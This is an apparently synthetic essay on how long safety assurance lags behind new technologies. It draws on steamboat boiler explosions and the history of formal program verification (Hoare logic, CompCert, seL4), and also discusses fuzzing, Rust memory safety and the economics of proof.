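# Does safety assurance keep pace with new capabilities? Evidence from software, cryptography and drugs, and what it implies for AI

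## What it means for assurance to keep pace, and how to date it

Safety assurance is the work of trying to establish whether a technology will do serious harm. Engineers test a boiler above its working pressure, regulators ask for trials of a drug, and cryptographers try to break a cipher before anyone relies on it. But people often adopt a technology before the methods for checking it exist, sometimes decades before. Software, cryptography and medicines have all gone through such a period, and the records are good enough to date it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is in one now, as developers release models that can do new things while the methods for predicting how those models will behave remain incomplete.

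A *capability* is something new that a technology can do, and it dates from when it comes into wide use rather than from the first working example. *Assurance* is evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will not fail in a stated way. Ross Anderson also ties assurance to a particular kind of failure in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. A product can therefore have excellent assurance against one failure and none against another.

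### Three kinds of assurance

**Proof at design time** is an argument from a description of the system. Its strictest form is formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually machine-checked, that the system meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. The proof covers every case the specification describes and nothing outside it.

**Testing before release** means putting a finished system under stress and observing what happens. It doesn't require a theory of why the system works, but it covers only the conditions the testers thought to try.

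**Monitoring after release** gathers failures from ordinary use. It can catch what nobody foresaw, at the price that somebody suffers the failure first.

Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, show why the third kind is hard to do without. Anderson estimates that they kill about as many people as cars do, often because a nurse presses the wrong key. In his photograph of two pumps, apparently the same model, one raises the dose with the "2" key and the other with the "5". Testing either pump alone would miss the danger, which arises only when a ward has both.

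### Four dates and two lags

Four dates describe the race between a capability and its assurance:

- *W*, the year the capability is in wide use;
- *F*, the year people recognise its main failure;
- *M*, the year a method exists that can detect or prevent that failure;
- *R*, the year the method becomes routine or required.

The **method lag** is *M* − *W*, and it is negative if the method came first. The **adoption lag** is *R* − *M*. They add up to *R* − *W*, the time that users went without routine protection. A dispute about when the method "really" existed therefore moves years from one lag to the other without changing the total. A dispute about when use became wide changes both the method lag and the total. *F* isn't used to calculate either lag, but it helps to explain them. A long method lag suggests a hard problem if recognition came early, but if recognition came late, it may only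 mean that nobody was looking for the problem.

### Dating the steam boiler

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because they risked explosions. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. These engines first came into wide use on steamboats, where their boilers began to burst. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, tells this history in a paper from the early 1990s, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

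Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly American steamboat explosion to June 1816. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that in May 1817, after a steamboat explosion at Norwich killed eleven people, a member moved for a committee on how to prevent such explosions. According to *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, published in 1872 by the boiler inspector Marten, the committee wanted wrought-iron boilers, inspected and tested, with two safety valves each loaded to a third of the test pressure. Also in 1817, a panel in Philadelphia made similar recommendations, asking for one valve to be kept locked and for boilers to be tested as gunmakers tested barrels. The Pennsylvania legislature ignored the panel, and the Commons put off a bill to certify steamboat boilers for three months, which was the customary way of dropping a bill (Hansard).

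To test a boiler, an inspector fills it with cold water, pumps the pressure above the working level and sees whether the metal holds. Not all engineers trusted this test in 1817, and one told the committee that a boiler strained to 200 pounds might afterwards burst at 40.

There was also no good account at the time of why boilers exploded. The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, supplied much of the explanation through experiments it ran from 1831 to 1836 with money from the US Treasury. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the experiments and presents its own statistics. The Institute showed that water in a boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, although many people believed that it did and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also found that the more water it threw into overheated steam,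 the further the pressure fell, whereas others had thought the water would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. The investigators also burst boilers in a quarry by raising the pressure slowly, which contradicted western steamboat men's belief that only a sudden jump could do it.

In July 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, the US Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. It required boiler inspections every six months but gave inspectors no test to apply. Less than two years later, the Senate Committee on Commerce called water pressure the only practicable way to test a boiler's strength, and found that inspectors seldom if ever used it. Some had issued certificates without going on board. The committee still listed spray flashing into steam in an overheated boiler among the causes of explosions, four years after the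 Institute had reported the opposite.

US Congress finally required the test in August 1852. Inspectors had to test the boilers of passenger steamers every year at one and a half times the working pressure, so a standard new boiler allowed to work at 110 pounds was tested at 165. They could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Rules for boilers on land came much later. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in March 1905, and the state published boiler rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME then wrote what it calls the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers (ASME). The 1914 edition came out in 1915, and by ASME's count, 49 of the 50 states have since written parts of the standard into law.

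The lags depend heavily on which of these events one picks. For passenger steamboats, with *R* fixed at 1852:

| Wide use dated from | Method dated from | Method lag (years) | Adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, Watt's patent expires | 1817, pressure test recommended | 17 | 35 |
| 1800 | 1836, Franklin Institute reports on explosions | 36 | 16 |
| 1816, steamboats on the western rivers | 1817 | 1 | 35 |
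| 1816 | 1836 | 20 | 16 |
| 1825, about 50 million person-miles a year on those rivers | 1817 | −8 | 35 |
| 1825 | 1836 | 11 | 16 |

The year 1800 is too early, since it marks permission to build the engines and not their wide use. Choosing between 1817 and 1836 is harder, because it depends on whether the 1817 remedies could have stopped most explosions without the later science. Marten's tally of causes gives a rough check. He recorded 1,046 explosions and assigned a cause to 649. Of these, 389, or 60 per cent, were due to worn-out boilers, faulty construction or collapsed internal tubes, which a pressure test could be expected to find at least some of the time. Another 21 per cent were due to excess pressure, the problem that a locked valve addresses. Marten warned that many of the assigned causes were wrong, and his list mixes ships, locomotives and factories, but it still supports 1817.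 If that date is right, the method lag was close to zero and nearly all the delay was in adoption, which took 35 years on passenger steamboats and 98 years on land, taking the ASME code as the end point.

The main failure on the western riverboats may instead have been low water in the boilers. Their feed pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, so the water could fall and leave hot metal bare. A separately driven pump solved this, but Langlois and colleagues find it spreading only in the years just before 1852. If low water was the main failure, the method lag is longer and the adoption lag much shorter.

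Dates also don't show how much harm people suffered in the meantime. Traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that there were 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1852, but explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.080 to 0.008 over the same period, before any effective law. In 1853, the first full year under the new act, there were 5 explosions. Regressions by Langlois and colleagues link the 1852 act to a clear drop and find no effect of the 1838 one. They also project that if the earlier trend had continued without the 1852 act, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual one in 1853, but less than twice by 1860. Eight years of data are too few to be sure, but the act seems to have sped up an improvement that was already under way.

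### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson told the boiler story as a warning to software engineers. Engines had improved faster than boilers, and she thought computer hardware had likewise improved faster than software engineering. Boiler makers added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated, but they did so without understanding what happened inside the boiler, and explosions kept increasing.

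The software counterpart she gave is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote among the versions. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where voting guards against random breakdowns. It delivers the promised reliability in software only if the teams make mistakes independently, and several experiments had cast doubt on that. She also pointed to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware interlocks with software checks. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave patients massive overdoses, and at least three died.

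Her advice was to keep critical software simple and to build up the science. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had licensed a nuclear shutdown system of about 6,000 lines of code, simple enough for its engineers to apply formal verification. The system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines, too many for the verification techniques of the time.

The comparison works well where safeguards failed because nobody understood the hazard. For example, the 1838 act ordered captains to open the safety valve at every stop, but the US Senate Committee on Commerce objected that doing this without pumping in water drained the boiler and tended to cause the explosions the act was meant to prevent. Missing science doesn't explain the long delay in adopting the pressure test as well, because the test needed no theory of steam. Owners had little reason to pay for it, and legislators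 were reluctant to interfere with private business.

### Safe enough and proved safe

A system that has been "proved safe" cannot fail in the ways its specification rules out, provided the proof's assumptions are true. Calling a system "safe enough" means deciding to accept the remaining risk in return for the benefit. No boiler in 1852 was proved safe. A boiler that passed inspection had held one and a half times its permitted pressure on the day of the test, but corrosion could weaken it by the next spring, so the act required a test every year.

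Steamboat passengers would have been in danger even if the boilers had been perfect. The US Senate Committee on Commerce tabulated 1,921 deaths in American steamboat accidents, of which boilers caused 886. Fires, collisions, storms and sunken trees caused the rest. Yet people travelled by steamboat in growing numbers, and by the standards of later transport they were not obviously reckless. Langlois and colleagues put boiler deaths at 0.040 per million person-miles in 1860, while American cars killed 0.055 people per million vehicle-miles in 1967. The units differ and the steamboat figure covers only explosions, so the two are comparable in order of magnitude at best.

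Anderson says a rough measure of assurance in a new product is whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough, then asks, "But how do you define 'enough'?" Personal experience is a poor guide. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a steamboat safety bill, said he had travelled widely and never had an accident. Even at the death rate of 1830, the worst year in the series, someone who travelled 10,000 miles by steamboat had about a 99 per cent chance of not dying in an explosion, so Benton would probably have had the same record whether steamboats were safe or dangerous.

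### Two biases in the historical record

Famous disasters are over-represented in any history of safety. Langlois and colleagues call this the "bias of the spectacular", and it affects the data as well as the politics. Marten suspected that the haystack boiler, a huge round vessel common at collieries, had exploded more often than any other type. Most of those explosions left no record he could find, because they happened in isolated places and hurt few people. Early successes are also under-represented, because a country with few accidents gives historians little to write about. The US Senate Committee on Commerce, for example, credited France's strict early rules with its comparatively few steamboat accidents. Choosing cases for their disasters will therefore make assurance look slower than it usually is.

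Technologies that people abandoned as unsafe also drop out of view, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Witnesses before the 1817 committee spoke a great deal about Woolf's boiler, a set of cast-iron tubes laid in the flames. Half a century later, Marten could find no details of any explosion of a Woolf boiler, although engineers had learned that cast iron was dangerous over a fire. If people give up a technology before anyone finds a way to make it safe, its method lag never ends, and a sample of surviving technologies will include only lags that ended.

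## Proving programs correct, from the first theory to the first verified systems

A program doesn't wear out, and its text, together with the rules of its programming language, determines what it will do with every possible input. In principle, then, someone could prove once that a program meets its specification, and the proof would hold until somebody changed the program. Alan Turing proposed a way of doing this when only a handful of computers existed. Almost sixty years passed before anyone completed such a proof for a realistic compiler or a general-purpose operating-system kernel.

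### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

Turing gave a talk called "Checking a large routine" on 24 June 1949, at the conference that inaugurated Cambridge University's EDSAC computer, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*. He began with long addition. Someone checking the total of five four-digit numbers has to do the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If they also have the total for each column, they can check the columns separately and finish with one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help their checkers in the same way, by writing down what should be true of the numbers in the machine's store at chosen points in the program.

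Turing's example computed factorials on a machine that could add but not multiply. The checker had to confirm that each assertion led to the next and that the last one gave the right answer. The checker also had to confirm that the routine would stop, which Turing suggested doing by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

According to Leroy (2021), *How can we reason about software?*, the American computer scientist Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea 18 years later. Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart and worked out which logical implications had to hold between them. He also saw that a computer might do much of the checking. He traced the method of proof to ideas of Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis and didn't claim to have invented it. Perlis later co-wrote the best-known attack on program proving.

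In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, replaced the flowcharts with rules that apply directly to the text of a program. His system, now known as Hoare logic, rests on three kinds of statement:

- A **precondition** is what must be true before the program starts.
- A **postcondition** is what will be true when it finishes.
- A **loop invariant** is true before a loop begins and true again after every pass through it.

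Hoare wrote *P* {*Q*} *R* to mean that if *P* is true before program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when *Q* finishes. A loop may run millions of times, so nobody can check every pass separately. Proofs about loops therefore rely mainly on an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. If one pass always preserves the invariant, so does any number of passes.

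### Hoare's division program

Hoare's example divides *x* by *y* using only subtraction, and produces a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*. The sign ":=" means "set to".

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

With *x* = 17 and *y* = 5, the program runs like this:

| Point in the run | *q* | *r* | *q*·*y* + *r* | Is *y* ≤ *r*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | yes |
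| After pass 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | no, so stop |

Dividing *x* = 17 by *y* = 5 gives a quotient *q* of 3 and a remainder *r* of 2. The loop changes *q* and *r* on every pass, but *q*·*y* + *r* stays at 17. The invariant is therefore *x* = *q*·*y* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0.

The run tests a single pair of numbers. To cover all of them, take as precondition that *x* and *y* are whole numbers with *x* ≥ 0 and *y* > 0. The postcondition is *x* = *q*·*y* + *r* with 0 ≤ *r* < *y*, which is what it means to divide with a remainder. The proof has four steps:

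1. **The invariant holds at the start.** The first two lines set *r* to *x* and *q* to 0, so *q*·*y* + *r* = 0·*y* + *x* = *x*. Also *r* = *x* ≥ 0.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** Suppose the invariant holds and *y* ≤ *r*, so the loop runs again. The new values are *r* − *y* and *q* + 1. Then (*q* + 1)·*y* + (*r* − *y*) = *q*·*y* + *r* = *x*. The new remainder is not negative, because *y* was no larger than *r*.
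3. **It gives the right answer at the end.** The loop stops only when *y* ≤ *r* is false, which means *r* < *y*. The invariant still holds, and the two facts together are the postcondition.
4. **The loop does end.** Every pass lowers *r* by at least 1, and *r* never goes below 0.

Hoare's formal version turns the second step into a manipulation of symbols. What must be true before the line "r := r − y" is whatever should be true after it, with *r* replaced by *r* − *y*. Working backwards through both lines of the loop turns the equation *x* = *q*·*y* + *r* into *x* = (1 + *q*)·*y* + (*r* − *y*), which follows from the invariant by simple algebra. Hoare called his twelve-line proof of this tiny program "excessively tedious", but a machine can check substitutions like these.

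Hoare's own proof left out the fourth step. He also set no precondition beyond a general assumption that all the numbers were non-negative, so his theorem covers division by zero, where the loop subtracts zero forever and the program never returns an answer. The theorem is still true, because it describes only what holds if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program stops. Floyd's version of the same program, two years earlier, required a positive divisor and included a proof that the loop ends. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division*, a modern version written for the program-proving tool Why3, does the same. Even for a five-line program, a valid proof can leave out something users care about if the specification omits it.

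Hoare thought that proofs would eventually be worth the effort, since programmers often spent more than half of a project's time on testing. But he didn't expect proofs to become widespread until much more powerful proof techniques were available. He also warned that a proof's guarantee depended on the compiler and the hardware as well as on the program.

### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

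Ten years later, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. They started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A mathematician explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, others rework and use it, and errors come to light along the way. This can be slow. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

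They thought program proofs could never go through this process, because the proofs are extremely long and contain no interesting ideas. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, so anyone who believed the result would be taking it on faith. They also didn't expect such a verifier to exist.

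De Millo and colleagues also objected that somebody has to turn what users want into a formal specification, and no proof can cover that step. Real specifications are also long and keep changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Because changing one line can break a program, they saw no reason to expect a proof of one version to hold for the next. They also pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

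Many readers were delighted. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were among those who wrote to congratulate the authors. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, said the article had explained why not to look for formal proofs of programs.

In the longest reply in the same set of letters, a verification researcher named Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers once did this translation by hand, and some objected when compilers took over. Programmers now trust compilers without reading their output, and Maurer hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way. Maurer also estimated that a computer running a million instructions a second could check all 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's derivation of mathematics from logic, in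 under two hours.

Maurer answered the objection about changing programs by arguing that proofs can be divided up in the same way as programs. Once a subroutine is proved correct, the proof of any program that calls it can rely on its precondition and postcondition, so a careful edit leaves most of the proof valid. Maurer largely agreed with the critics about specifications, accepting that verified programs would still have bugs, such as sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that they shouldn't.

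The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also replied, in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). Commenting later on the letter, he complained that the article offered a choice between ignoring verification and taking a completely unrealistic view of it, though he admitted that quite a few people had held that view. Thirty years after the article, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan concluded in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) that verified compilers and verified parts of operating systems had shown the gloomy predictions to be wrong.

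That seems right about the length of proofs. A checker only applies fixed rules to each line, so it can be a small program, and people can examine the checker and the specification instead of the proof. But distrust of proofs written by hand was reasonable. Henry Spencer (1986), in *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)*, remarked on how many errors people had found in small published programs that were supposedly proved correct. This supports De Millo and colleagues' doubts about unread proofs, but it is also a good reason to have a machine check proofs. Their objection about specifications has held up better, because machine checking doesn't address it.

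### CompCert, a verified compiler

Compiler bugs are a particular problem for anyone who proves programs correct, because the compiler can introduce an error into a program whose source code has none. From the mid-2000s, Xavier Leroy led work at INRIA, a French research institute, on a compiler called CompCert. It translates a large subset of the C language into instructions for the PowerPC processor, which is popular in aircraft. The theorem, as stated by Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is roughly:

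*For every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B that is not an error: if the compiler turns S into C, and S has behaviour B, then C has behaviour B.*

"Behaviour" here means whether the program stops or runs for ever, and its sequence of inputs and outputs. "Error" means an operation that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. If the source program performs such an operation, the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not guarantee how often the compiler succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so Leroy relied on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people need.

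CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes. Leroy's team proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole chain does too. They avoided a hard proof for the step that decides which values share the processor's few fast storage slots, called registers. Unverified code proposes an arrangement, and a verified checker then makes sure that no two values needed at the same time are in the same register. If the check fails, compilation stops. Checking an arrangement is much simpler than finding a good one, so the team only had to prove the checker correct.

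The work came to 42,000 lines in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and took about three person-years. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran about 12 per cent slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

Everything that a proof takes for granted is its **trusted base**. Leroy listed CompCert's:

- the formal definitions of C and of PowerPC instructions;
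- the parser, which reads the source text, and the assembler and linker, which produce the final file, none of them verified at that time;
- the tools that turned the Coq code into a compiler that runs;
- Coq itself.

One of the letters in 1979 had asked who would verify the verifier. Leroy worried least about this, because a small kernel inside Coq rechecks every proof. He thought the formal definitions were perhaps the most delicate part. People can check them only by comparing them with the written standard and with what programmers actually do.

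### seL4, a verified kernel

The kernel of an operating system has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C follow an abstract specification of what it should do.

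They did this in two stages, with a detailed design in between. At each stage they proved *refinement*, which means that the more detailed version can do only what the more abstract version allows. Anyone who later wants to show that the C code has a before-and-after property of Hoare's kind can therefore prove it about the specification instead, which is less work because the specification is a third of the size.

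Most of the effort went into invariants, as in the division program, but Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Their model lets the programs running on the kernel do anything, so the results hold for malicious programs as well as faulty ones. Given the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and attackers cannot take it over with a buffer overflow, a common attack that writes past the end of a block of memory.

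The proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the management of the processor's caches, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where the team worked, added in its slides that the proof does not imply that the kernel is "secure". Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for a related kernel with hand-written assembly, but the fast routine they timed had not yet been verified.

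Less of the system now has to be trusted without proof. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool for some processors now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users there no longer have to trust the compiler or linker. Assembly code, cache handling and start-up code still depend on careful manual review. The original proof, done before AI could write such proofs, took 20 person-years, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025).

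### Looking for bugs in verified software

If proofs like these are sound, any bugs found should be in the trusted base. Two groups of researchers searched for bugs.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr published a study that tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids operations that C leaves undefined, so each program should have only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly, so the researchers could find errors without knowing the correct result in advance.

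The researchers found bugs in every compiler they tested, including GCC and CompCert, but CompCert's were in parts that the proof did not cover. The optimising stages of the other compilers produced wrong code, and the researchers found no such errors in CompCert's verified stages. Random testing can't show that a compiler has no bugs, but because the same method found plenty in the others, the lack of such errors in CompCert's verified stages is good evidence that the proof made a difference. Some of the gap may be because CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC and so has fewer chances to get one wrong.

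Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked in 2017 at three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and must stay consistent even when messages go missing. By reading the code and testing it, they found bugs that could crash servers or give users wrong results. They traced these to the trusted base: mistakes in specifications, faults in the verification tools, and above all unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network. They found no errors in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct. (Security protocols, which must also withstand a deliberate attacker, developed their own methods of proof.)

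Both studies suggest that proof removed the errors it covered. But users still lose service when unverified connecting code crashes a server. How much they gain from a proof therefore depends on how small the trusted base is and how thoroughly people have tested it.

### How long the method took

Programmers could test their software from the beginning, so the lag here is only for proof. Its length depends heavily on which two dates are used. The year 1949 stands for the first computers, and 1965 is an approximate date for the delivery of large software such as IBM's operating system OS/360.

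| Method dated from | Method lag from 1949, first computers (years) | Method lag from 1965, large software (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949, Turing's assertions | 0 | −16 |
| 1969, Hoare's rules | 20 | 4 |
| 2006, CompCert | 57 | 41 |
| 2009, seL4 | 60 | 44 |

The most useful comparisons match a method with the kind of software it could handle. Turing's assertions worked on short routines like those of 1949, so the lag for small programs was about zero. Nobody could apply them to a whole working system, and De Millo and colleagues could still say in 1979 that nobody had verified one. For software that people depend on, the better estimate of the lag is 41 to 44 years. Counting from 1949 gives up to 60 years, but that includes years when there was hardly any such software to verify, the same mistake as dating high-pressure steam from the end of Watt's patent.

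The lag could arguably be shorter or longer than the estimated 41 to 44 years. Ontario Hydro's engineers had applied formal verification to their small shutdown system by the early 1990s. If that counts as the same method, the lag falls to about 25 years. But seL4 is tiny even compared with the large software of the 1960s, and in 2009 the method still did not extend to systems that large.

Turing had described the problem in 1949, so late recognition doesn't explain the delay. The 18 years before Floyd's rediscovery suggest that some of it was due to neglect. But most of the delay came after Hoare published his rules in 1969, while researchers were working on the problem, which suggests that proving realistic software correct was very hard.

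## Why most software went without proof, and how proof became cheap

By the mid-1990s, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, which engineers changed thousands of times a year, and aircraft flew with millions of lines on board. Hardly anyone had proved any of it correct. In the 1970s it had been reasonable to expect that unreliability would limit how large software could grow, because professional programmers delivered code with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle bring down a whole system. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996), who had published his rules for proving programs 27 years earlier, set out to explain why the predictions had failed.

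### Hoare's explanation

Hoare's evidence on safety came from an analysis by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers, only ten or so were caused by software errors, and most of those were from radiation overdoses in cancer treatment. The count looks low, because in 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi missile through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. Even with those deaths added, software errors would account for only a per cent or two of the total.

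Hoare attributed most of the success to ordinary engineering. Managers had learned to have designs reviewed before anyone wrote code, and designers had to rework a design until their colleagues were convinced it was right. Hoare thought the most crucial step was turning the customer's needs into a specification, because finding a single error there could justify all the effort.

Hoare also defended testing against Edsger Dijkstra's remark that it can reveal the presence of bugs but never their absence. When a part fails a test in a well-run factory, engineers look for the fault in the production process and fix it. Hoare thought software tests likewise exposed weak methods and careless programmers. He wanted people to design the tests before the code existed, and to choose among them at random at the last minute, so that nobody could tailor the program to pass.

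Many programmers took the cruder approach of fixing each bug as it turned up. Hoare compared this to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp, yet it seemed to work for software. He conjectured that some bugs cause failures almost at once, so programmers find them early, and that the rest hardly ever cause any.

He illustrated this with some rough arithmetic. In a large, stable system, a typical newly found error might need circumstances that recur only once in 5,000 years. If a hundred such errors still turn up every year, the code must contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 of them. Fixing each one as it turned up would remove only a fifth of them in a thousand years. Customers could tolerate the other 400,000 because they use software in much the same ways every day and rarely reach the parts where those errors are.

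The last part of the explanation was over-engineering. Cheap memory and fast processors let programmers build in a margin of safety, as civil engineers do with a beam. Programs check for exceptional cases that other code has already ruled out, ignore messages that look implausible, and restart quickly after a fault. Background checks that find damaged records and reset them lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. These checks occasionally lose data. Telephone callers don't notice the loss, but Hoare pointed out that air traffic controllers would.

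Proof contributed indirectly, because research on how to prove programs correct had given programmers good reasons to avoid jumps from one part of a program to another, and to declare what type of value each variable may hold so that a compiler can check it. Hoare reckoned that the best practice of 1996 rested on research completed more than twenty years before. He thought a gap of about twenty years was healthy, since an industry that adopted results while the research was still going on would suffer whenever the research failed. His estimate applies only to ideas about programming, as proof itself had not reached ordinary practice at all.

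### Random testing and safer languages

Hoare's account of harmless bugs assumes ordinary use. An attacker looks for inputs that no ordinary user would send, and so may find and exploit a bug that would otherwise stay hidden for 5,000 years. As computers went online, such bugs became the main weakness of software that people had only tested and debugged.

In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory. Two years later Google launched OSS-Fuzz to find such bugs in open-source software before attackers did. It uses *fuzzers*, which run a program on enormous numbers of damaged inputs, keep the ones that reach new parts of the code, damage those further, and report any input that causes a crash. By Google's count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities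 and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. The creator of afl-fuzz, one of the best-known fuzzers, wrote in a forum discussion, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that such tools had already automated at least 80 per cent of vulnerability research.

Other engineers tried to stop programmers from making the errors. Many of the worst vulnerabilities are *memory-safety* errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, for example past the end of an array. C and C++ allow this. Rust, a newer language, mostly does not, because its compiler rejects code that it cannot show to be safe, except in sections marked as unsafe. In effect, the compiler carries out a small proof every time it runs. The proof covers only a narrow class of errors, and programmers have to write code in a form the compiler can check.

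Google's Android team has published the best figures on how much this helps. Memory-safety errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. In November 2025, the team's Jeff Vander Stoep reported that the share had fallen below 20 per cent for the first time. The team had by then found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on a single bug is very uncertain, and attackers have had less time to study the Rust code. But even if the true Rust rate were a hundred times higher, the C and C++ rate would still be about fifty times as high.

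### When proof is worth its price

By 2025, then, anyone thinking about proof had to compare it with good, cheap alternatives. Suppose that review, testing and a safe language have done what they can, and that a proof would remove *N* of the remaining errors. If each has a probability *p* of causing trouble during the life of the product, and the trouble would cost *C* on average, the proof pays for itself when its own cost *V* is less than what it saves:

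*V* < *N* × *p* × *C*

The verified kernel seL4 gives an idea of *V* when people write the proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that 20 person-years of work on it produced 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each of its 8,700 lines of C. At Hoare's rate of one to ten errors per thousand lines, a program of that size would reach customers with between 9 and 87 errors. Removing each error by proof would take between a quarter of a person-year and a little over two person-years, or roughly $50,000 to $500,000 if a person-year costs $200,000.

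Other projects needed less proof. The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). But few ordinary programs have errors worth even tens of thousands of dollars each to remove, especially if most of those errors rarely cause trouble. Software companies can also release a fix after a bug appears, and their customers bear most of the cost in the meantime. Hoare observed that error rates fall dramatically in any industry once the cost of errors falls on whoever made them. Steamboat owners had been in a similar position, since a burst boiler killed passengers and crew while the owner lost only the boat.

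Intel was on the other side of the inequality in 1994. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that Intel's new Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. The chip used a lookup table to divide numbers, and five entries were missing. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see a wrong answer once in 27,000 years, which would make the bug one of Hoare's harmless ones. But with a million such users, somebody would get a wrong answer about every ten days, and IBM thought errors would be much more frequent than Intel did. The table was etched into the silicon, so Intel could not correct it in chips it had already sold. In December 1994 it offered to replace them for anyone who asked, and it set aside $475 million.

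At $200,000 a person-year, the same money would have paid for more than a hundred proofs the size of seL4's. Chipmakers turned to proof. In 1995 researchers working with AMD, Intel's main competitor, proved that the division routine of AMD's next processor was correct. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported that for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, they had made proof the primary check and dropped one standard kind of testing entirely. The work took about twenty person-years, roughly as much as seL4. That was a reasonable cost for Intel, which sells millions of copies of a product it can't patch.

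### AI and the cost of writing proofs

Outside chips and a few critical programs, proof stayed rare. Volunteers and companies have been trying to verify Rust's standard library, which contains tens of thousands of functions. At first they wrote contracts by hand, stating what must be true before and after each function runs. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the number of handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. A team at Amazon then built a tool that automatically sets up a check for every suitable function, using inputs that stand for all possible values at once. This covered about ten times as much.

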